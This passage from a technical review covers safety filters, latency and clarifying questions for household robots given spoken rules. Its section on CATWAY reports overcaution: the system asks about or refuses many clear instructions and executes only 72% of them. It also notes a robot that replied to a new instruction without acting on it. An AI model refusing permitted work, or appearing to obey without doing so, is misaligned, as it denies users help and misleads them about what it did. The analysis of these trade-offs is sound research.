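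Feng and colleagues built two versions. The faster one, which takes about 2 milliseconds per step, runs the nominal command as long as the predicted margin stays above 25 centimetres, the radius of the robot. Otherwise it switches to the safest sequence it has found. The slower one, which takes about 10 milliseconds, tests 25 standard commands, discards those that would use up the safety margin too quickly, and picks the remaining one closest to the nominal command. The slower version gave smoother motion under rules such as "move slowly near the bed".

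Neither version formally guarantees that the robot will stay safe, since the random samples may miss the only safe path and the simulation may end just before a problem. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little because the robot can stop within a few steps. Their simulated robot has a top speed of 1.5 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s², so it stops in half a second and less than 40 centimetres. The argument is convincing for a robot vacuum but would be weaker for a robot carrying a pan of soup, which can't brake that hard without spilling it.

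In 7 of their 110 simulated runs, the filter also kept overriding the planner until time ran out, even though a safe path existed. Their experiments do not show whether a reachability-based filter would have done better, because every version they compared used the sampling-based one.

#### Control barrier functions

CORE, the system that infers rules from camera images, uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach a boundary. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a robot arm with rules such as not moving a cup of water over a laptop. The software fits a smooth, rounded shape around the laptop and the space above it, and $h$ is positive outside this shape. The arm must satisfy the same kind of inequality as CORE's robot, $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, but $\alpha$ varies with the caution needed.

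In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used $h^2$ for normal movement and $\tfrac{1}{4}h^2$ for careful movement, so the careful arm could approach the boundary only a quarter as fast. With either setting, an arm that starts outside the forbidden space stays outside.

This guarantee requires that the robot can always obey the inequality, which may be impossible when $h$ is distance alone. CORE's rule would limit a robot 10 centimetres from a rug to an approach speed of 2.5 centimetres per second. If the robot is already moving at 1 metre per second, brakes of the strength assumed above cannot slow it enough to comply. The function $d - v^2/2a$ would work because it subtracts the braking distance. Brunke and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the software controls the speed of each joint directly, which is reasonable for a slow arm but less so for a heavy mobile robot.

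Several inequalities can also conflict with each other, so Brunke and colleagues turned the rule about keeping a cup upright into a preference, much like the soft constraints in E2-CARE.

The filter ran 45 times a second. In 40 trajectories steered by a person, the arm never broke a constraint while the filter was on. With a filter that covered only collisions and other physical limits, an arm carrying water near books violated a constraint 65% of the time. In a small user study, people completed 132 transport tasks an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

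A VLM can also adjust the level of caution while the robot moves. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) does this from camera images, and its robot left 40 centimetres more room around a person than around a harmless object of the same shape. The VLM took 0.158 seconds per answer, while the controller needed a new command every 0.017 seconds. The VLM therefore ran separately, and the controller kept using its latest answer, so a slow reply never delayed braking.

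#### Monitors that block planned actions

An earlier approach checks the robot's plan but doesn't change its movements. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) translated English constraints into temporal logic and then into an automaton, which tracks what has happened so far and which steps are permitted next. When a language model proposed an action, Safety Chip checked it against the automaton. If the action broke a rule, the software blocked it and prompted the language model for another, including the reason in the prompt.

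For example, the language model might propose walking to the bathroom when a rule requires the robot to visit the living room first. Safety Chip would reject the step, and the model would send the robot to the living room instead. None of the motion filters above can enforce this kind of order on its own, because whether the robot may enter the bathroom depends on where it has already been.

Yang, Raman and their colleagues tested 20 simulated household tasks with up to five constraints each, using GPT-4. When they put the constraints only in the model's prompt, just 56% of runs were safe. With Safety Chip and formulas that experts had checked, 100% were safe, and the robot completed 98% of its tasks. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten constraints, the same two methods had safety rates of 34% and 100%. A current model would probably follow constraints in its prompt more reliably than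 GPT-4 did, but it still wouldn't be guaranteed to follow them.

Safety Chip treats "walk to the kitchen" as a single step, so it doesn't control the path or speed. If the exercise mat lies between the robot and the kitchen, the monitor may approve the step and the robot may drive over someone's legs. A household robot would also need a motion filter.

### Learned policies and robot arms

Many rules for robot arms concern events that are hard to describe with distances, such as spilling a bag of rice or knocking over a stack of plates. Researchers have therefore trained safety filters on camera images. These filters use a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how the robot's actions will change that state. Software can then learn an approximate value function for latent states without laying out a grid.

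Such filters normally learn one fixed idea of failure. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, made theirs adjustable by letting the user supply a picture of the outcome to avoid. If $z$ is the current latent state and $z_c$ is the latent state of the picture, the failure set is

$$\mathcal{F} = \{z : -\text{sim}(z, z_c) \le \delta\}$$

The function sim measures how similar the two scenes are, and $\delta$ sets how similar they must be to count as a failure. In training, any image in the dataset could serve as the forbidden image, so the filter can take a new one without retraining. With a simulated car, AnySafe kept 92.4% of runs safe, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on a single fixed region.

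Agrawal and colleagues also tested AnySafe on a real arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. The filter let the brush move freely until the chocolates came near the place shown in the picture. A person steered the arm, so the experiment did not test the filter with a learned policy. The method works only for images like those in its training data, and a condition such as "while I'm exercising" is hard to express in a picture.

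Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, specified the constraint with a sentence instead of a picture. A single filter takes camera images and an instruction such as "avoid the milk box", processed by the part of the model π0.5 that handles images and language. In a simulated block-moving task, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of runs, but task completion fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%.

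These results are far too weak for a home, although the filter responded to the words. When Tabbara and colleagues steered the arm towards one object at a time in the block task, it touched the object named in the constraint in 26% of runs and an unnamed one in 74%. With objects that had not appeared in training, it touched the named one in 52% of runs. Poor vision explains only some of the collisions, since a version with perfect information about the scene still collided in 46% of the original block-moving runs.

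Learned filters have weaknesses that more training may not remove. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe scene and an unsafe one can share the same latent state. The filter must then treat both alike, so it either blocks a harmless action or allows a dangerous one. The world model's prediction errors also carry over into the value function. *When World Models Lie* tries to reduce this problem by making the filter more cautious whenever recent predictions have been wrong.

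Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, keep a learned policy but do not rely on a learned judgement of safety. The policies they use assign a probability to each of a few actions, such as moving 20 centimetres ahead or turning by 30 degrees. For each action, their software simulates what would happen if the robot took it and then switched to a backup policy designed to satisfy a temporal logic formula. It removes the actions after which the backup policy would fail and rescales the rest:

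$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{b \in S} \pi(b)} \quad \text{for } a \in S$$

Here $\pi$ gives the policy's original probabilities and $S$ is the set of actions that remain. Suppose a policy gives 60% to moving ahead, 30% to turning left and 10% to turning right. If moving ahead would lead onto the mat, the software removes that action, and turning left rises to 75% and turning right to 25%. The robot therefore keeps as much of its learned behaviour as the rule allows.

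The tests covered navigation in a simulated home, not manipulation. The rule required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others while it looked for a laptop. Three learned policies broke this rule in every run when unmodified. With the new method, they followed it in all 200 runs of each configuration. One policy's success rate at finding the laptop fell from 81.5% to 71.5% or 59.0%, depending on the backup, while another's fell from 100% to 99.0% or 95.5%.

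Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot will always satisfy the formula if the simulation matches the real robot exactly and the backup policy can satisfy the formula from the start. They wrote the formulas themselves and assume that the robot knows the regions in them. For a resident's spoken rule, translation would have to supply the formula, and grounding would have to supply the regions.

The work by Brunke and colleagues comes closest to constraining a learned policy on a real arm. In a kitchen, their filter stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. A language model inferred those constraints, but the filter would enforce a user's constraint the same way if the software could express it as a suitable $h$.

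### When the constraint itself is wrong

All these filters enforce the constraint they receive, whether or not it is the one the user meant. Even a perfect filter keeps the robot out of the failure set in the user's mind only if the inferred set covers it:

$$\mathcal{F}^* \subseteq \hat{\mathcal{F}}$$

In Santos and colleagues' work, the phrase "floormat and weights" produced a region that was too small, so the reachability guarantee did not cover the whole exercise area.

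In Safety Chip, mistranslated rules reduced both safety and task completion. Without expert checks on the formulas, the safety rate fell from 100% to 84% on rules about the order of rooms and to 94% on more varied household rules. Task completion dropped to 76% and 88%, respectively, because the monitor blocked actions that the real rules allowed.

The same caution applies to Brunke and colleagues' perfect record, because they counted violations of the constraints that their language model had produced. On a separate test set, the model found 99% of the correct constraints, but only 60% of the constraints it wrote were correct. A robot arm could therefore obey every constraint on its list while avoiding many harmless movements.

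Adding a second model to check for violations would not yet solve the problem. Tabbara and colleagues gave eleven vision-language models pictures of a robot arm and a stated constraint, then asked whether the arm had violated it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the most accurate overall, caught 56.4% of the violations, and GPT-5.5 caught 52.8%. Several smaller models almost never reported a violation.

Santos and colleagues recommend calibrating the VLM's output by measuring its errors and enlarging the forbidden region until it covers the true one at a chosen rate. AnySafe sets $\delta$ in a similar way, so that its failure set includes, for example, at least 90% of the scenes a user would consider failures. Setting $\delta$ for the sweeping task took 4,000 labelled images, far more than a resident would label for one exercise mat.

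## What happens when the instruction comes late

People often think of a rule only when they see the robot about to break it. Someone doing sit-ups looks up, sees the robot two metres away and says "keep off the mat while I'm exercising". The robot can't respond until the person has finished the sentence, or at least reached the word "mat". It then has to recognise the speech, interpret it and update the filter before it starts to brake or turn.

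If the robot keeps its speed $v$ until it brakes with deceleration $a$, it travels

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{speech}} + t_{\text{recognition}} + t_{\text{interpretation}} + t_{\text{update}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 0.5 m/s, with braking of 1 m/s², the robot's braking distance is 12.5 centimetres, which it would also cover in a quarter of a second of waiting. At household speeds, the robot therefore travels much farther while listening and computing than while braking.

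### The same command at three moments

Santos and colleagues tested the effect of timing in their simulated home gym. They gave the robot the command "Avoid the floor mat and weights" 6, 9 or 12 seconds after it set off. Updating the filter took about 3 seconds, even with warm-starting. When the command came at 6 or 9 seconds, the update finished in time for the robot to avoid the exercise area. At 12 seconds, it was too late to keep the robot out completely, and the filter could only try to get it out of the unsafe set as fast as possible.

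The planner without a filter failed even when the command came at 9 seconds. It slowed the robot down, but the robot could not turn fast enough to enter the narrow free passage beside the exercise area. This planner did worse than the filter even though it could use the new region without waiting for a three-second update. The filter's advantage was that it accounted for the positions and headings from which a turn would come too late.

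The experiment covers one room and one route, so the three times do not show how early a resident must speak elsewhere. The simulated robot also received the whole command at the stated moment, so the results do not include the time a person needs to say it. At its top speed of 1 m/s, the robot can travel three metres during a three-second update alone. If it slowed to its lowest speed of 0.1 m/s during the update, it would travel about 30 centimetres.

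### How long interpretation takes

Ravichandran and colleagues timed five VLMs on CORE's task of writing safety rules from a camera image. The last column of the table shows how far a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel during one judgement.

| VLM | Time per judgement | Unsafe regions predicted correctly | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.2 s | 67% | 1.1 m |
| Llava 13B | 2.7 s | 0% | 1.4 m |
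| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1 s | 85% | 2.1 m |
| Llava 34B | 6.0 s | 56% | 3.0 m |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 26.6 s | 73% | 13.3 m |

Qwen3-VL was slow because it reasons at length before it answers, and it was still less accurate than Gemma 3 27B. The smaller Gemma model would save about a metre of travel, but it missed a third of the unsafe regions. Leaving out the written justification cut the larger Gemma model's time to 2.8 seconds but made it less accurate, as described earlier.

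A slow model also prolongs each mistake, because the robot has to wait for the next judgement to correct it. In the two simulated runs where CORE found the right constraint too late, the VLM missed it at a critical moment and identified it afterwards. In one hospital run, the VLM listed a bin and a table but omitted a wet-floor sign that was plainly visible in the image.

The safety guarantee for CORE depends on this timing too. Ravichandran and colleagues calculated it for a robot that moves at 0.35 m/s, starts four metres from any undetected unsafe region and gets a judgement about every three seconds. The robot takes 11.4 seconds to cover four metres, which is enough time for three judgements, but only two if each takes the 4.1 seconds they measured. Assuming their cautious detection rate of 75%, the chance of missing the region every time then rises from 1.6% to 6.3%. If a resident speaks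 up when the robot is one metre from the region, the robot can reach it in 2.9 seconds, before the model completes a single judgement.

These times probably overstate the delay for a stated constraint, because CORE's VLM has to discover the rule, while a resident who says "keep off the mat" has already supplied it. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 took an average of 1.3 seconds to interpret a spoken correction, but it did not have to find anything in a camera image. In CORE, locating the named things and placing them on the floor grid took another 0.75 seconds on average, and sometimes much longer.

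### Adding up the delay

Suppose the resident speaks for two seconds, the VLM takes 4.1 seconds and the filter takes three seconds to update. At 0.5 m/s, the top speed of the real robot used by Santos and colleagues, the robot travels

$$0.5 \times (2 + 4.1 + 3) = 4.55 \text{ metres}$$

before the new filter takes effect. Many living rooms are no longer than that.

The sum is only an illustration, because its figures come from different systems. The 4.1 seconds come from CORE, whose filter needs no three-second update, and the three seconds come from Santos and colleagues, whose detector produces no justification. The two seconds of speech are a guess, and the sum leaves out speech recognition. With the sampling-based filter of Feng and colleagues, which applies a new rule at its next step, the distance would fall to about three metres, which is still too far if the person speaks when the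 robot is two metres away.

### When the robot is already on the mat

By the time the robot has understood a late instruction, it may be standing on the mat. The mathematics behind CORE excludes this case. Ravichandran and colleagues assume that an update never declares the robot's present position unsafe. If $x$ is that position, and $h$ is the distance to the edge of the safe area as before, the assumption is

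$$h_{\text{old}}(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; h_{\text{new}}(x) \ge 0$$

The guarantee that the robot will stay in the safe area holds only if it starts there. For a wet-floor sign, this is often a reasonable assumption, because the robot can see the sign from several metres away and update its map before it arrives. But the robot treats an ordinary mat as free floor until the resident speaks. $h$ can then jump from two metres to minus half a metre in one update, which means the robot is already outside the safe area and the guarantee no longer applies.

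The filter's next action depends on its type. CORE's rule, $\dot h \ge -0.25\,h$, would require a robot half a metre inside the forbidden region to move outwards at 12.5 centimetres per second or faster, so standing still would break the rule. The required speed falls as the robot nears the edge. If the nominal policy keeps pushing inwards and the filter makes only the minimum correction, the robot will still be five centimetres inside after nine seconds. Ravichandran and colleagues' formula for the direction of increasing $h$ is also correct only on the safe side of the edge. On the mat it would point further in, so a developer would have to reverse its sign there.

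The reachability filter works better here because it still steers the robot towards safety from inside the unsafe set, as it did when the command came at 12 seconds. But Santos and colleagues keep all forbidden regions in a single set, so the filter treats a bare part of the mat the same as the part where someone is lying. It could send the robot over the person's legs if that is the quickest way off the mat.

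### Reacting to the first word

A robot can react to a sentence before it understands it. The next table uses the same illustrative delays and assumes the robot detects a voice in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s².

| Response to the voice | Distance travelled, including braking |
|---|---|
| Continue at 0.5 m/s until the new filter is ready | 4.7 m |
| Stop when the sentence ends | 1.1 m |
| Slow to 0.1 m/s at the first word | 1.1 m |
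| Stop at the first word | 0.3 m |

Stopping at the first word saves more than four metres of travel, far more than switching to any of the faster models in CORE's comparison. It also makes the speed of the later steps much less important, because a robot that is standing still has time to use a slow and accurate VLM.

A robot that stops whenever it hears a voice will also stop for speech that has nothing to do with it. If people in the room say 200 sentences in an hour and each one stops the robot for three seconds, it loses ten minutes. A television would make this worse. The robot could instead stop only for a few words such as "stop", "no" or its own name, which a small program can recognise without a language model. But then it would keep driving if someone said "keep off the mat", which contains none of those words. Slowing down for any voice and stopping for the urgent words seems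 a sensible compromise, though the robot would still travel about a metre if the speaker used a sentence without those words.

Stopping also does little good once the robot is on the mat, since the person wants it to leave. The robot could back out along the path it came in on, which was clear a moment ago, but on a pale rug this would leave a second set of wheel marks.

### Stopping with a load

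Telling a robot to stop can be dangerous when it is carrying something. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, tested emergency stops on a seven-jointed arm holding an open, eight-centimetre-wide cylinder of water. They triggered the stop when the cylinder was moving at about half a metre per second.

A controller that braked smoothly but ignored the liquid stopped the arm in 0.73 seconds. The water tilted by 22.3 degrees, rose 16.4 millimetres up the side and spilled. A second controller treated the water as a swinging pendulum and repeatedly calculated the quickest stop that would keep the tilt within five degrees. It stopped the arm in 0.87 seconds, and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. If the arm slowed evenly in both cases, the gentler stop needed only about three centimetres more distance, which is worth it to avoid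 spilling hot coffee on someone lying on the floor.

But the arm needs a reasonable model of what it is carrying. When Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately made the pendulum 50% too long, the tilt reached 8.1 degrees. When they made it 50% too short, the water hardly moved but the stop took 0.99 seconds. They note that a coffee mug is harder to model than a cylinder. Their method also lets the arm move in any direction while it stops and treats all directions as equally hazardous, but next to a person, swerving left may have very different results from swerving right.

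Tsai and colleagues add that a robot may drop its load or lose its balance if it freezes abruptly. In one of their thought experiments, someone steps in front of a robot carrying a full container. To avoid both the person and a spill, the robot must start braking earlier than it would with an empty container. A load therefore leaves less time to interpret a late instruction. Asking the speaker what they meant also takes time, and *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) points out that a robot holding something unstable may have to reach a safe position before it speaks.

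### Correcting a robot while it moves

Roboticists have worked for several years on ways to correct a moving robot by speech, mostly to help it finish a task. *No, to the Right* (2023) presented a system that accepted remarks such as "tilt down a little bit" at any point while an arm was putting a book on a shelf. Earlier systems of its kind took one instruction for the whole task. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Yell at Your Robot*, proposed pushing the arm instead, which avoids the delay of speech. Their software turns the push into words for the language model's next prompt.

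*ExpressMM* (2026) lists later systems that accept changes mid-task, including Hi Robot. In Hi Robot, a VLM breaks a long instruction into short steps, which a second model carries out. According to *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), Hi Robot acts on a new remark only after finishing the current step. If that step is "drive to the sofa", the robot may cross the mat before it acts on the remark.

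VITA-E avoids this wait by running two copies of the same model. One controls the robot while the other listens and can interrupt at any time. To teach the model to stop, Liu and colleagues inserted "Stop!" commands at random points in recorded movements. On a real humanoid robot, spoken stops worked in all 30 trials and switching to a new task worked in 28. In the failures, the model misclassified the new instruction as conversation and replied without changing what the robot was doing, which could easily lead a resident to think the robot had obeyed.

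Liu and colleagues do not report how long the stops took. Spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average, but a stop should be quicker because the model outputs the halt command before any words. They motivate their work with a late personal constraint, a request not to clean the bedroom yet because the baby is asleep. But their trials tested stopping and switching, and did not check whether the robot would stay out of the bedroom afterwards.

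Wang and colleagues provide the best timing data, from 18 people aged 74 to 90. A robot scratched each person's arm, fed them and wiped their forearm with a cloth, and they told it to move, speed up or press harder. The robot kept moving while the person spoke and paused only once the speech service had delivered the complete sentence. On average, it resumed with a changed motion 1.7 seconds after the person finished speaking. The language model took 1.3 seconds of this and the motion planner 0.4.

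The study limited the tip of the arm to 0.1 m/s, so it could move at most about 20 centimetres while someone spoke a two-second sentence. That is acceptable when the robot is wiping a forearm, but it is a long way for a spoon near someone's face. A vacuum moving at 0.5 m/s would cover a metre in the same time. The low speed limit probably did as much for safety as the quick language model.

These corrections also don't create the kind of constraint a safety filter enforces. If a person tells this robot to keep away from their elbow, the software shifts the points of the planned path away from it once, and a later correction can move them back. To protect a painful elbow, the robot would have to pass the instruction to its filter as well as its planner.

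### Fast reactions and slow reasoning

Robots can also gain time by separating fast reactions from slower reasoning. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) combines a fast detector of unusual observations with a slow language model. When the detector raises a warning, the robot makes only movements that keep its prepared fallback plans possible, which usually slows it down. The language model then either lets the robot continue or selects a fallback. If the model responds within a known time limit, the selected fallback is guaranteed to still be available.

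In a home, the sound of a voice could serve as the warning. But the fallback plans would have to be safe whatever the sentence turned out to mean, and a personal constraint can rule one out. For example, a robot that retreats to the hallway whenever someone shouts will be in the wrong place if the sentence is "keep off the hall rug". With a model as slow as Qwen3-VL, the robot would also have to keep its fallback plans available for almost half a minute, which in a small room means standing still.

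A robot can also lose time after it has finished reasoning. Tsai and colleagues argue that the delay that matters runs from the change in the world to the change in the robot's movement, including any actions the robot has already committed to. Many learned policies output a batch of actions at once. A batch of 16 actions at 20 per second lasts 0.8 seconds, during which a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 40 centimetres. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that listen and speak, describes one remedy, a controller called MIRA that commits the robot to only a short stretch of movement and leaves the rest open to revision.

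*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) takes the separation further. A large model interprets images and language, and a very small neural network chooses the final action from that model's summary and simple sensor readings, such as distances from a laser scanner. The network is small enough that software can prove it behaves safely over large parts of its input range, whatever the large model reports. A runtime check covers the rest, and the robots committed no safety violations in any test environment.

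The laser scanner does not register a flat mat as an obstacle, so this fast layer could protect the person on the mat but not the mat. If the sensor reading is the robot's position, engineers could express the mat as a forbidden rectangle. Corsi and colleagues run their proofs once, before deployment, because the proofs take a lot of computation. If a resident added a rectangle mid-workout, it would be too late to run the proofs, and the robot would have to rely on the runtime check.

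Tsai and colleagues identify a related problem for every design of this type. The fast layer needs enough context to act before the slow layer has finished, and the rule must keep its meaning when it passes from one to the other. For the mat instruction, the slow layer processes the condition "while I'm exercising", but the fast layer receives only a patch of floor to avoid. If the person stands up and walks away, the fast layer will keep the robot off that patch until the slow layer detects the change.

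## When the robot should ask

A robot that has stopped in time can ask the user what they meant, but every question has a price. Someone halfway through a set of sit-ups has to pause, listen and answer, and after the tenth such question in a week they may stop giving the robot rules at all. If the robot doesn't ask, it may protect the wrong mat. Assuming that the answer would prevent the mistake, asking is worthwhile when

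$$p_{\text{wrong}} \times c_{\text{mistake}} > c_{\text{question}}$$

If a mistake is twenty times as bad as an interruption, the robot should ask whenever it has more than a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong. That chance is hard to estimate because language models are often overconfident. A model that reports 95% confidence may be right much less often. Roboticists have therefore looked for ways to decide when to ask without relying on the model's confidence being accurate.

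### Conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented an early solution called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers chosen to contain the right one at a rate the user specifies.

Their example is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E for anything not listed. The model then picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score. KnowNo decides which scores are high enough as follows:

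1. People collect example instructions and mark the correct option for each. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples.
2. The software records the score that the model gave to each correct option.
3. The user chooses an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$, such as 15%. With 400 examples, the threshold is the 341st highest of the recorded scores, because 85% of 401, rounded up, is 341.
4. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. It acts if one option remains and asks if there are several.

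Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and a user says "stay off the mat". The model gives the exercise mat 0.65, the doormat 0.25, the bath mat 0.07 and "not listed" 0.03. Two options are above the threshold, so the robot asks whether the user means the exercise mat or the doormat. If the exercise mat had scored 0.85 and the doormat 0.10, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the 400 examples and the new instruction are ranked by the score of their correct option, the new instruction is equally likely to take any of the 401 places, provided it comes from the same source as the examples. Its chance of landing in the top 341 is therefore 341/401, or just over 85%. In practice, Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that one set of examples can serve for all later instructions.

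This argument holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gives correct options lower scores, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5 in a kitchen task, 87% of plans were still correct, but the share of tasks in which the robot needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

In one experiment, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to partly hidden preferences. The target success rate was 75%, and the robot reached 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked in 58% of its steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. Few households would tolerate so many questions, although a current model would probably need less help.

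The guarantee also has conditions that are hard to meet in a home. The user has to answer correctly, so the guarantee no longer holds if they say "don't know". The text given to the model must describe the relevant objects, so a mat the camera missed may never appear among the options. The examples must resemble the instructions the robot will hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect examples from its own user, but labelling 400 took between an hour and a half and four hours, and a resident is unlikely to do this for household rules.

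Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over all instructions. If 80% of instructions are requests and the robot keeps the correct option for 95% of them, it can reach an overall rate of 85% while keeping the correct option for only 45% of the rest, which might be the prohibitions. A manufacturer would need to calibrate prohibitions separately.

### Asking while writing the formula

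*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to translating instructions into temporal logic. It builds each formula one piece at a time. A piece may be an operator such as "always" or a statement such as "the robot is in living room 1". For each piece, it queries GPT-4o ten times and uses the share of matching answers as the score, so it works even with commercial models whose probabilities are not available.

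If several candidates pass the threshold, the software asks a second model, DeepSeek V3, the same question and keeps only the candidates that pass with both models. If more than one is left, it asks the user to choose.

A formula is correct only if all its pieces are. If a formula had eight pieces, each independently right 95% of the time, the whole formula would be right only 66% of the time. Sundarsingh and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning each calibration formula the lowest score that either model gave to a correct answer at any step. KnowNo treats multi-step plans similarly.

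| Target | Correct formulas | Formulas with a question to the user | The same without the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 36.5% |

The instructions were mostly for delivery robots but included prohibitions such as "Never pick up crate 8". The second model removed most of the questions with almost no loss of accuracy. Many of the first model's errors were misplaced brackets, which a second model can easily catch. A second model helps less when a personal fact is missing. If neither model has been told which mat the user means, any agreement between them is a guess, and the robot will act on it without asking.

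The method also failed to detect when instructions were unlike those used to calibrate it. Sundarsingh and colleagues kept the threshold from the delivery tasks and tested it on instructions about communication, exploration and talking to people. With a target of 95%, 79.5% of the translations succeeded, yet the software asked the user about only 3.5% of the formulas. With a target of 99%, the figures were 84.5% and 6%. A robot calibrated on errands could likewise store wrong household rules and ask hardly any extra questions that would alert its owner.

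Another weakness is that someone has to decide what an ambiguous calibration sentence means. One test instruction was to avoid a region until reaching a certain street "while" delivering an item. This could mean two separate duties or a fixed order, and the researchers chose the first. They acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the user interprets such wording differently. If the people who label the examples take "while I'm exercising" to end when the person steps off the mat, the robot may confidently store that version for a user who meant the whole workout. It would not ask, so the user also needs a way to check rules the robot is confident about.

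### Putting a price on each mistake

KnowNo counts fetching the wrong cup and microwaving a metal bowl as one error each. Erik Derner's *CATWAY* gives them different costs. The robot can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and the instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Derner assigned a loss to each combination:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
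|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot multiplies each loss by the probability of that condition and takes the action with the lowest total. Suppose an instruction has an 80% chance of being clear, a 15% chance of being ambiguous and a 5% chance of being unsafe. The expected losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{execute:} &\quad 0.80 \times 0 + 0.15 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 20 = 1.75\\
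\text{ask:} &\quad 0.80 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.90\\
\text{refuse:} &\quad 0.80 \times 4 + 0.15 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 0 = 3.65
\end{aligned}$$

so the robot asks. The small chance of danger makes the difference. If the instruction were 85% likely to be clear and 15% likely to be ambiguous, executing it would cost 0.75 and asking 0.85, and the robot would go ahead.

To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times and then rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. A small statistical model, fitted to 432 labelled household instructions, combines the answers. The ratings mattered because the ten classifications were often identical. Without the ratings, two of the six model configurations never executed a clear instruction. In two new settings, a factory cell and an indoor delivery robot, one of those configurations classified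 42 instructions as clear in all ten samples. All 42 were clear, but the robot would have asked about every one.

On 441 household test instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 when the prompt simply told the model the costs, 0.82 for an agent without a safeguard and 0.83 when the prompt asked for a decision without mentioning costs. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household set and the two new settings, even when a scripted user insisted. Across the six configurations, it refused immediately 849 out of 852 times and asked a question the other three times.

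This caution led CATWAY to ask questions about 29% of the household instructions, compared with 23% for the prompt without costs. It also executed only 72% of the clear instructions, compared with 92%. The test set contained many ambiguous and unsafe instructions, so a real household might get fewer questions. But even if every instruction were clear, more than a quarter would still lead to a question or a refusal. A conformal rule did about as well in the two new settings, with an average loss of 0.053 compared with CATWAY's 0.052, and it executed no unsafe instructions either.

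Derner tested decisions about written descriptions. No robot moved, and the users' replies were scripted. He also chose the losses himself, and owners may have different priorities. If someone who hates interruptions raised the loss for a needless question from 1 to 3, the loss for asking in the worked example would be 2.50. The robot would then execute an instruction with a 5% chance of being unsafe. A manufacturer should therefore limit how far an owner's irritation can affect decisions that involve danger.

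### Why the costs change for a constraint

CATWAY and KnowNo judge requests, which a robot can safely refuse because it then does nothing. But a robot that refuses a constraint carries on without it, which may be the most dangerous choice, while accepting a needless constraint usually just leaves some floor uncleaned. Derner's table assigns no penalty to refusing an infeasible instruction, such as one that mentions a mat the robot can't find, so it would be a poor guide for some new constraints.

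Suppose the robot gives a probability $p$ that the user's rule covers a particular mat. Avoiding the mat needlessly costs 1 a day, and driving onto it against the user's wishes costs 20. The robot should avoid the mat if

$$20p > 1 \times (1 - p), \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

These values are only illustrative, but they show how much the decision can change. The bath mat in the earlier example scored 0.07 and did not pass the threshold, but if that score is an accurate probability, the robot should stay off it until it has more information.

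### Obeying every reading until the user answers

The cautious default for an ambiguous rug, avoiding every one the user might mean, extends to any unclear constraint as an interim rule: the robot obeys every plausible reading until the user says which one is right. If $C$ is the set of readings that passed the threshold and $\mathcal{F}_y$ is the failure set under reading $y$, conformal prediction gives

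$$P\Big(\mathcal{F}^* \subseteq \bigcup_{y \in C} \mathcal{F}_y\Big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

as long as the calibration examples are representative and grounding finds the right region for each reading. The user's answer does not appear in this formula, so the robot is protected against a wrong answer, or none, for as long as it keeps the interim rule. KnowNo and ConformalNL2LTL wait for an answer instead, so their results do not show how well the rule would work in a home.

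When the readings of a rule differ in degree, following the strictest one also satisfies the others. If "don't go near the cot" might mean half a metre or two metres, the robot stays two metres away. If a rule might be temporary or permanent, the robot treats it as permanent for now.

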